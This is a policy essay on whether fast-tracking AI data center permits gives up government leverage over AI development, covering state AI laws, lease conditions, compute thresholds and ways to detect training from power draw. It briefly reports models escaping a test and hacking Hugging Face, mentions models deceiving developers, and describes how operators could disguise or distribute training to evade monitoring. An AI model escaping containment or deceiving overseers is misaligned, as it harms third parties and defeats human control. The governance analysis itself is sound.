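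The disclosure statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. None of the three laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before it trains or releases a model. They give the states information and a way to punish companies that withhold it or lie. A critic of exemptions could fairly reply that, because a state cannot block a model under these laws, it should think hard before giving up its power to block a data center.

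### From a law on paper to enforcement

Even the powers in these laws are mostly untested. Employees can sue a developer that breaks SB 53's whistleblower rules, but only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In September, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but neither statement was an enforcement action.

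The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a "foundational but limited regulatory regime".

SB 53 failed to cover an early real incident in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why the gap exists, since a break-in at another company can fall outside it. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a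 "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Industry opposition had already weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covers. Exemptions that make the industry richer could help it weaken future bills.

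But these losses were not permanent. Illinois adopted annual audits less than a year after California had gone without them. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A serious incident evidently changed the politics, and California was free to respond whether or not its data centers had gone through environmental review.

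The European Commission may be the first to use its powers on a large scale. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing.

The separate-powers argument is also weaker for the United States government than for the states. It granted the federal exemptions, but California, New York and Illinois passed the AI laws. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, and some in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The federal government could still create its own powers over AI developers, but until it does, it has to rely on older laws and whatever it can negotiate.

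### Procedure and the strength of government

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives a more general reason to doubt that cutting procedure weakens a government. The paper is about American federal agencies as a whole, not AI or data centers. Bagley uses "procedure" to mean all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past before it can act.

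In 1946, Congress set fairly simple requirements for agencies, which had to give notice of a proposed rule, take comments and explain the result. People could challenge the rule in court. From the 1960s onward, judges demanded fuller notice and answers to every important comment. Congress and successive presidents added reviews of costs and benefits, paperwork and effects on small businesses. Bagley thinks few of these requirements are unreasonable alone, but that together they can stop an agency from acting. He includes NEPA among them because judicial review of environmental studies made lawsuits a regular part of building highways and licensing power plants.

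Lawyers usually defend such procedures by arguing that they make agencies legitimate and keep industries from capturing them. Bagley argues that the procedures do less for either purpose than lawyers assume, and sometimes make matters worse. He points out that Republicans who wanted weaker regulation proposed more procedure, including oral hearings with cross-examination before an agency could adopt a major rule. If adding procedure weakens regulators, removing some ought to strengthen them. An essay published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes how "abundance" liberals, who want government to get more built, took up this argument.

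The argument could apply to AI. A federal agency that wanted to write safety rules for AI models would face the same notices, reviews and lawsuits, and AI companies can afford to contest every step. A rule that took four years to adopt might describe models that were no longer in use. On this view, people who want strong AI regulation should welcome a political movement that has grown impatient with procedure.

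But the procedures that governments have cut for data centers are mostly not the ones that would slow down an AI regulator. BAAJA makes it harder for neighbours and environmental groups to sue over an approval, but a company can still sue over an AI safety rule. Bagley himself observes that stricter judicial review tends to help "those who have the most to lose from government action". That is usually the company when an agency regulates one, but often the people living nearby when an agency approves a data center. Limiting residents' lawsuits therefore gives the government more power over residents, but not over the developer.

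BAAJA even adds procedure in some places where a government might want to refuse approval. For example, states that deny water quality certificates face a heavier burden of proof. The project certainty provisions similarly restrict federal agencies that want to revoke or change an approval. Anyone who accepts Bagley's argument has a reason to object to these parts of the law.

Faster reviews could help by freeing officials for other work, but agencies may use the time to approve more projects. Anthropic noted that every agency has a limited number of qualified permitting staff and recommended assigning them to large AI training sites.

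Bagley calls the choice of procedures an "optimization problem" rather than claiming that all procedure is harmful, and he admits that there is little good evidence about how most procedures affect the balance between efficiency, legal rights and public accountability. His view leaves room to shorten the litigation over a data center while requiring its owner to report who uses it and how much electricity it uses. A government that wanted more power over AI companies would also have to give an agency the authority and money to deal with them. New York has begun to do this by creating an office that can write AI rules, and Illinois by making large developers pay the costs of the agency that administers its law.

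## The case for trading speed for obligations

Some supporters of faster approval think the government should grant it only if companies accept obligations on AI in return. They agree with the critics that sites and permits give the government bargaining power, and with the defenders that companies should build quickly and at home. Their case rests on one detailed proposal and one real trial, which President Trump ended after six months.

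### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed that the federal government set up "Special Compute Zones" for training AI models. Each would hold clusters, or groups of connected computers, of at least 5 gigawatts. Clusters that large would be about 50 times the size of the largest then running and would need as much power as several nuclear plants produce. Companies can train a model far from the people who will use it, so the zones could go wherever power was easiest to supply, such as federal land, the sites of closing coal plants and places with good geothermal resources.

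The government would first appoint a coordinator and list suitable land. It would then use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. One part of the Act would require manufacturers to fill the zones' orders for turbines and transformers before those of other customers. Another would let the government lend money for new kinds of power plant "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thought this phrase might allow officials to waive environmental review, and perhaps to override state and local zoning. It acknowledged that this would break with practice, since projects under the Act have so far had to go through NEPA review.

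In return, companies would have to make their data centers secure enough to keep out the most capable attackers, mainly hackers working for foreign states. As a starting point, IFP listed existing standards, including those the government applies to defence contractors and to cloud services that hold its sensitive data. It thought these were not enough, so it also wanted government agencies to help by screening employees, guarding chip shipments and attacking the data centers' networks to find weaknesses.

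Companies don't already adopt strong security, according to IFP, because they are racing each other. A company that put money, staff and time into it alone would fall behind its rivals, while much of the benefit would go to the public, which would suffer if a hostile state stole a powerful model. Each company therefore has a reason to spend too little, even if all of them might prefer that everyone spent more. If the government makes security a condition of something they all need, no company falls behind the others by complying.

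Faster access to power could be worth a great deal to these companies. IFP estimated that a year's electricity for an AI chip costs about 5% as much as a year's share of the hardware cost, so a company loses far more by leaving its chips idle than by paying a high price for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt data center costs about $550 million. If the cost scales with size, saving a year on a 5-gigawatt site would be worth about $27.5 billion. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a developer would accept an expensive security program to save a year.

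The developer would accept the obligations only if building in the zone were a year faster than building elsewhere. Exemptions that go to everyone shrink that advantage. BAAJA's deadlines and limits on lawsuits, for example, help a project whether or not its owner has promised anything about AI. A government that wants to offer speed in exchange for obligations has to keep the ordinary route slow for companies that refuse its terms, and supporters of faster permitting would find that awkward to recommend.

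The obligations are also hard to enforce. IFP's precedents include the CHIPS and Science Act, which required semiconductor companies that took subsidies to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports on their security and take money back if they break the terms. But a government can't take back the time a company saves through a regulatory exemption. Once a company has its permits and buildings, it will keep an inconvenient promise only if it still needs something from the government, such as a lease or a loan.

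The conditions also fall short of giving the government control over AI development. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal, Tim Fist of IFP argues that developing the best models at home would let the United States withhold their capabilities from its adversaries. That control would cover only who else gets the model. A company could meet every security requirement and still release a model that no outsider had tested. But officials who had probed its networks and screened its staff would know a good deal about the facility, which could help a later regulator.

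### Executive Order 14141

President Biden had already tried a version of this trade. He signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. In the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training the most advanced models. The departments were to invite bids by the end of March and choose the winners by the end of June. They were to aim to have the data centers fully permitted by the end of 2025 and fully operating by the end of 2027.

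The winners would own their buildings but lease the land, and the departments were to write a long list of conditions into the leases. Many of these concerned the buildings and their power supply. Developers had to pay every cost, including the environmental reviews and a market rent, and to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. Other conditions applied to AI itself:

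- Developers had to follow security standards that protected, among other things, *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it.
- They had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a government body within the Commerce Department, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of their models' risks.
- They had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer the government access to the models on terms at least as good as the market's.
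- They had to report their investors, and limit the role of anyone to whom the departments objected on national security grounds.

Biden's White House presented the obligations as a way to "hold AI developers accountable". The evaluation condition was broad, covering any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A company could not have avoided it by training a model on private land and then moving it to the federal site to serve customers. But the condition was also weak, because it required cooperation with testing without saying what would follow if a test went badly, and it gave the institute no veto over training or release. The departments also did not have to impose any term that they judged inconsistent with their legal powers or the public interest.

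IFP thought the order was a poor bargain. In its view, Biden had no comprehensive plan for speeding up permits, set security requirements that were too weak, and insisted on clean power without accounting for how much developers would need gas turbines in the near term. If that is right, the government offered developers too little speed and used much of its bargaining power on clean energy.

Officials were losing interest in the AI conditions before the order was revoked. In April 2025, after the deadline for inviting bids had passed, the U.S. Department of Energy published only a request for comments, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). The request kept Biden's timetable, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, but cited one of Trump's orders as the policy behind it. Its section on lease terms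 covered costs, liabilities and compliance with state and local electricity rules. It did not mention securing or evaluating models, though Biden's order was still in force.

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, with one sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order still offered federal land but set no conditions about AI. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained that Biden would have "saddled" developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). A president who objected only to those requirements could have removed them and kept the security and evaluation terms. Because Biden had put everything in one order, revoking it removed the AI terms too.

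The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether developers would have accepted the AI conditions. The four Energy Department solicitations that Perkins Coie lists, for land in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, all came out between September and the end of October 2025, when developers no longer had to accept or refuse Biden's terms.

### What the later solicitations asked for

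The U.S. Department of Energy still asked a lot from bidders. In *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), it offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, some of it on the site of a Manhattan Project uranium plant. On part of the land, the department hoped to save time by relying on a 2011 environmental assessment, which had found that a range of industrial uses would do no significant harm. On another part, local zoning did not apply. Bidders could also seek federal loans for up to 80% of eligible energy infrastructure costs, although a developer who got the land below the market rate might not qualify.

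The terms still reflected Biden's concern about investors. A bidder had to be an American company with majority domestic ownership and control, and had to disclose its foreign connections and those of its partners. If any of this changed during the lease, it had to tell the department within 15 business days. The department would keep reviewing the project for foreign influence, and if it found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce, it could end the lease with no right of appeal.

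The department also kept the ordinary powers of a landlord. Officials could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. The tenant needed written approval to sublet and could use the land only for purposes the lease expressly permitted. When the lease ended, early or not, the tenant would have to remove its buildings at its own cost, unless the government chose to keep them without paying for them.

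The general lease requirements include nothing about evaluating AI models or protecting their weights. The department said its list was not exhaustive, and a solicitation only opens negotiations, so a signed lease could contain more. The department also claimed the right to end a lease because of a tenant's investors, so it could presumably have asked for the right to end one if the tenant refused to let the government test a model.

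The weighting of the selection criteria also suggests that the department cared most about the return to the government and the bidder's finances, and least about the project's description and plan. According to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, applicants at Idaho National Laboratory could discuss providing computing power to the government in their proposals, but the department did not make this a condition.

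The Air Force asked for less in its public notice. In October 2025 it offered land at five bases that it called "underutilized", as Defense News reported in *US Air Force to lease base land for private AI data centers* (2025). It wanted money for the land and, if a developer built a power plant there, the right of first refusal on the electricity. It might buy computing services from the data centers but did not promise to. The leases could run up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. If a lease that long left out an obligation, a dozen later administrations could be unable to add it unless the tenant agreed or the lease allowed the change.

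Federal land gives the government something to bargain with when it comes with power or speed that a developer can't get elsewhere, and otherwise may give it nothing. Perhaps the Air Force could not have asked developers for much more than it did. It had chosen five bases partly for their infrastructure, so it presumably expected some interest, but no company bid for its land at one of them, Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, as Miller reports in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Developers wanted other military land more. The Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations over sites of more than 1,000 acres each, at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

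### Obligations about electricity bills

BAAJA shows that Congress can attach obligations to faster permitting. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the bill directed federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report separately how much electricity they sold to data centers. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. That estimate, by the consultancy Grid Strategies, depends on rules that regulators have not yet written.

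These rules were part of a bargain between politicians more than a bargain with developers. Heinrich promoted the bill as a way to make data centers "pay their fair share", and 15 Democrats voted for it in the Senate. A company can't avoid these costs by choosing a slower route. The obligation is also harder to escape than a condition on federal land, because it applies to data centers on private land too.

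The companies' Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 also dealt with electricity bills, not AI models. So twice in one year, politicians who wanted something from the companies asked for money for the grid, which is unsurprising because voters had complained about their bills and data centers had become an issue in the midterms. This suggests that there was no trade over AI because politicians didn't ask for one. Companies that would accept billions of dollars in grid costs might also have accepted testing of their models, which would probably cost them much less. But they may fear a regulator's power to delay a model more than they fear the expense.

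### Public ownership instead of a trade

The AI Now Institute would also use federal land to impose conditions, but for a very different purpose. It would prefer to ban data centers there. If they are allowed, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls on Congress to require that public research institutions own and operate all of them.

Under some of its terms, a data center that drew on a local aquifer or a regional transmission line would need state and local approval. It would have to run on new renewable power at every hour, without diesel backup generators. Its operator would make payments to replace the local taxes not owed on federal land and report to a federal agency every month.

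The institute would also require the computers to serve public research, including approaches to AI that don't depend on ever larger models. It would ban uses such as weapons research, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. Forbidding whole categories of work goes further into AI development than Biden's limits did, since he asked developers to cooperate with tests.

However, the limits would apply only to public data centers. The companies that train the most powerful models want to own their facilities, so they would build on private land and the government would have no lease with them. The institute might accept that result, because it doesn't want to help those companies grow. IFP wants to help them build, on federal land or elsewhere, in exchange for better security. For legal authority, the institute relies on Congress's power to set terms for the use of federal land, whereas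 IFP relies mainly on the president's existing powers to speed up permits and lend money.

### Where to write a condition down

A condition on AI can mean very different things depending on the document that contains it.

| Form | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost the company | Whether it outlasts a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, by instructing agencies | Nothing, until an agency turns it into a lease term or regulation | Only until a president revokes it |
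| Lease | The agency that manages the land | The site, and possibly the buildings on it | Yes, but new officials can ignore a breach or agree to drop the term |
| Permit | The agency that issued it, and sometimes neighbours who sue | A fine or the loss of the permit | Usually, until it expires |
| Statute | The officials it names, and sometimes private parties | Whatever penalty the legislature sets | Yes, until the legislature repeals it |
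| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | Bad publicity | As long as the company finds it worth keeping |

An executive order is the quickest instrument to write, but also the weakest. Trump's order on data centers has a standard clause that bars anyone from suing the government to enforce it. If an agency neglects an order's conditions, as the Energy Department seems to have done in April 2025, only the president can enforce them.

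A lease would have protected Biden's conditions better than his order did. Suppose a developer had signed one in June 2025 that required it to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate its models. That term would probably have survived when Trump revoked the order a month later, because it would have been part of a contract. His officials could still have chosen not to enforce it, and outsiders could seldom have compelled them to. But the next administration could have started enforcing it without the developer's consent.

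The penalty in a lease can be too large to be useful. Eviction from a data center that cost billions of dollars would be a severe punishment for handing over a test result late, and a company might reasonably doubt that any official would order it. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would be more believable. Biden's order took a step in this direction by requiring the Defense Department to write regulations, with penalties, on protecting the computers at its sites. The regulations were due within a year, but Trump revoked the order six months after Biden left office.

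Permits are poorly suited to imposing conditions on AI development. They can last for years and carry real sanctions, but the regulator generally couldn't require a test of an AI model, for the same reasons it can't refuse an air permit because of the model.

A statute can reach every developer, including those that never ask the government for land, but its penalties are often light. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of its AI law, which is small compared with the value of a site. Congress could combine the strengths of statutes and leases by requiring federal agencies to put security and evaluation terms into every data center lease. A president could not revoke that requirement without Congress, and a company that broke the terms could lose its site. The requirement would still bind only companies that wanted federal land, and no company wanted the land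 at Arnold.

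## Can control over sites and electricity become control over AI development?

A promise about AI, whether in a lease or a statute, does little unless officials can tell when a company breaks it and can respond. Data centers seem well suited to both because they are huge, can't move, and stop working without electricity. But land and electricity determine how much computing a company can do, while most AI policy concerns how the company uses that computing, such as which models it trains and how it tests them. If control over sites and electricity gives a government little control over that use, then waiving permits doesn't give up much power over AI development.

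### Why compute looks governable

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone. Officials can measure how much computing the chips do. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of these chips. The paper argued that a government could therefore see who was developing advanced AI and influence which systems got built, when and by whom.

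Only part of a government's control over AI development depends on the data center itself. Governments restrict access to chips mainly through export controls, which work because so few companies make the chips. A categorical exclusion for a data center in Texas doesn't affect those controls. The site and its power supply matter mostly for detecting and measuring AI development.

Several governments have set legal thresholds for the amount of computing used to train an AI model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26. An executive order from President Biden, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government.

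Biden's order also required companies to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. This was probably the most direct federal rule on AI computing sites so far, and it was not tied to permits. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so the rule covered clusters on both private and federal land. It ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

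### What the electricity reveals

Suppose an official knows only that a site draws 1 gigawatt. Three assumptions turn that into an amount of computing:

- The site runs 600,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.
- Each accelerator can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication.
- The accelerators achieve 35% of that rate on average, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

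Multiplying the three gives about 5.25 × 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, the site would take about 2.2 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The second assumption matches the processors in Nvidia's GB200 systems at the 16-bit precision that developers have commonly used for training. The first is a little generous. A rack of 72 of these processors draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 600,000 of them would use the whole gigawatt and leave nothing for cooling. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth, the site can power about 500,000 processors and takes 2.6 days. The 35% is a guess, though a reasonable one for a large training run. A site using Nvidia's previous generation of chips would take about twice as long, and one with newer chips would be faster.

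So even if the official's estimate were three times too high, the site could still pass 10^26 operations within about a week. Rahman cites an estimate that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. The site could do that many in about 11 hours.

The official can't tell from this sum whether anyone is training a model there. The same gigawatt could power a service that answers questions from millions of users, or hundreds of small experiments that each stay far below any threshold. The company might also split the site and give a fifth of the chips to one large run. That run would still pass 10^26 in 11 days, and the total on the meter might hardly differ. The amount of electricity also doesn't show what a model can do or whether its developer has tested it.

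Estimating a site's computing capacity from its electricity use is more useful for ruling out possibilities than for establishing what the site is doing. A small site can't complete a frontier training run quickly, and rising power use is a reason to question a company's claim that it has stopped training. The estimate also doesn't require an environmental review. Rahman notes that frontier-scale data centers are too large to hide because they can be detected through grid data and satellite images.

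### Telling training from other work

A better meter could help show whether a site is training AI models or serving users. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Chips that serve users handle requests that arrive at irregular times, so their power use lacks this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the cycle and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. The paper tests whether the program could detect training at a site whose operator claimed to be serving users.

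When the operator made no attempt to hide, the program caught at least 96% of the training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. If an inspector judged each of the day's 288 five-minute periods separately, a site that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day. Judging a whole day's readings together would work better, and the researchers found that it also caught most of the runs that an operator had tried to disguise.

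The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Utilities normally bill from meters that record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is too infrequent to show the beat at all. But an inspector could clamp a suitable meter onto the input cable of an existing data center without having to trust the owner's equipment, so a government could require one in 2029 even for a building it had exempted from review in 2026.

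The evidence is preliminary because the researchers simulated the power readings rather than taking them from a real data center. Other kinds of work with a similar pattern of power use can also trigger the detector. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving users. After a model's initial training, developers improve it by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding good results, and much of that computing resembles ordinary use.

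*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring data instead of power, using a device that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that a verifier can check it later. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine several methods, including limits on how fast chips can communicate and readings of power, heat and network traffic. Its drafters expected readings from outside a data center to give only "some clues" about the work inside.

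All of these methods depend on developers continuing to train in a few large places. Rahman's modelling suggests that a determined developer could spread a large run across many small sites, with some loss of efficiency, and Rahman recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers as well as watching buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training methods keep improving, large runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, share the concern but expect export controls to remain useful. For now, the leading American companies are building some of the largest industrial sites in the country, which are easy to find. If that changes, control over sites will lose importance to control over chips.

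### Refusing a site

A town that turns down a data center, or a federal agency that declines to lease land for one, can limit how much new compute a company gets. The refusal doesn't affect the machines the company already runs. The company also decides what to give up, so it could cut back its free chatbot and keep the training run that worries the government most.

A zoning board, like an air regulator, would be vulnerable in court if it refused a project because of what an AI model might do. A permit condition about AI would also be legally risky. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when a government demands property in return for a building permit, the demand must be connected to the harm the building would do. A town that demanded access to a company's models would have trouble showing that connection.

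Legislatures have more freedom than zoning boards. Congress, for example, could make compliance with AI safety rules a condition for building any large data center. Among the existing powers over sites, the federal government's power to set lease terms on its own land is the easiest to adapt to AI, but it applies only to companies that want that land.

### Cutting off the power

Texas has come closest to giving officials the power to disconnect data centers. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers who want at least 75 megawatts. Those who connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely during "firm load shed", the stage of a grid emergency when the operator cuts customers off to keep the whole system from failing. Before that stage, the operator can order a large site with backup generators to run them or use less power. Applicants must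 also disclose their backup generators and any similar connection requests elsewhere in Texas.

The same equipment could stop a training run, although Texas authorised its use only for grid emergencies. Utilities elsewhere generally have to serve any customer who pays and follows the terms of service. A legislature could make violating an AI law another ground for disconnection, and new Texas sites would already have the hardware.

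Even if officials had the legal authority to cut a data center's power, doing so would be a clumsy way to control AI development. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so a company that lost power might lose a few hours of work and then continue somewhere else. The cutoff would also affect everyone who relied on the site for other services, so officials would be reluctant to use it except in an emergency. A site with its own gas turbines, like the one at Abilene, might not need the grid. To stop that site, a regulator would have to shut down the turbines or the pipeline that feeds them.

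A power cut would be most useful if a developer had lost control of a model or openly defied a court order, but it is a poor way to make a company finish a safety test. In the first two cases, a government wants to stop everything at once and doesn't need to know what each chip is doing.

### Reports and inspections

Utilities already know how much electricity each data center uses, and the regulators who supervise them can often get the figures. Congress has been considering wider reporting. *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 9372, intended to improve how officials analyse data centers' use of energy and water. It also covers the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider making large customers pay the full cost of new power plants and grid upgrades. The energy figures could be used in the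 kind of calculation above, but an AI regulator would also want to know the number and type of chips, who controls them and how much computing went into the largest runs. Biden's order on training runs covered more relevant information than any energy bill does.

Inspectors already enter data centers. Fire officials check the wiring and air regulators check the generators, each for the purposes their laws allow. An inspector walking through could count racks and perhaps identify the chips. But the machines look the same whether they are training a model or serving one, so the inspector would need the company's records, a network device or a suitable power meter to tell which.

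Private companies have accepted more intrusive supervision of their sites than this. The treaty proposal notes that there is plenty of precedent for governments to monitor private facilities continuously. Congress could require such monitoring at large data centers, and it would be easier to add to an existing building than most pollution controls. To get the information, the government still needs a law that specifies what operators must declare and lets someone check it.

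### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use control over data center construction to gain control over AI. They announced their moratorium bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The sponsors openly want to slow AI itself, and the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the delay would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

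The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The 20-megawatt threshold is sensible if the aim is to cover large training runs, because on the assumptions used earlier, a site of that size would take about 110 days to reach 10^26 operations.

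The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition, on AI safety, would require the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before their release, to make sure they did not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Others would require companies to share AI's economic gains with workers and the public, keep data centers from raising electricity bills, and allow affected communities to reject the centers.

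The bill therefore uses data center construction as leverage for AI regulation. At present, AI companies that dislike regulation can get what they want if Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, inaction would keep them from building new data centers, so they would have a reason to help pass an AI law. They would also have a reason to lobby for repeal, which would take a much shorter bill than meeting the moratorium's conditions. Whether the moratorium led to regulation would depend on whether the coalition that passed it could hold together for longer than the industry could wait.

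In the meantime, the bill would not stop anyone from training models at existing sites. A 1-gigawatt data center that was already running could perform 10^26 operations about 165 times during a year's halt. The ban on upgrades might stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, because the bill defines a data center to include equipment such as server racks. But the bill does not define "upgrading", and companies would surely argue that ordinary replacement is maintenance.

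The safety condition also concerns products "before those products are released", so the required approval might never apply to a company that trains a very capable model and uses it only for internal research. During the halt, the bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, noise, wages, financing and more, but not on its chips or training runs. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify those reports and enforce the halt.

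The sponsors dealt better with the possibility that companies would build abroad. Their bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. This would be drastic, since hardly any country could qualify soon. It would rely on control over chips because control over American land could not stop companies from building in other countries.

When the senator announced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. By July, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that the push for a moratorium was "going mainstream" among Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027. Yet in its latest major decision on data centers, Congress passed BAAJA, with Democratic votes.

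### Rules for training itself

Many people who work at AI companies want the government to be able to slow AI development, but they have asked for tools other than control over sites and electricity. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Its supporters use *pacing* to mean controlling how fast AI's abilities advance, which could include slowing down without stopping. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers.

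The full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not mention permits, land or electricity. It says that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter asks for preparation and does not commit anyone to slowing down, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Still, it is informative because its signatories know how companies train models and wanted a way to slow them all down. They thought the necessary tools did not yet exist, even though governments already had many ways to delay a building.

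Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter and went further in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI's abilities so that work on its risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a possible federal law on the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its parts:

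- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
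- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities advanced across the industry.

Unlike site permits, these powers would let an official stop one training run while the rest of the data center kept serving customers. A company could not avoid the rules by keeping a model internal or by training it in a building that already had its permits. Amodei's plan also uses physical controls, but their purpose is to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. It would keep chips from China and stop Chinese users from using American data centers remotely.

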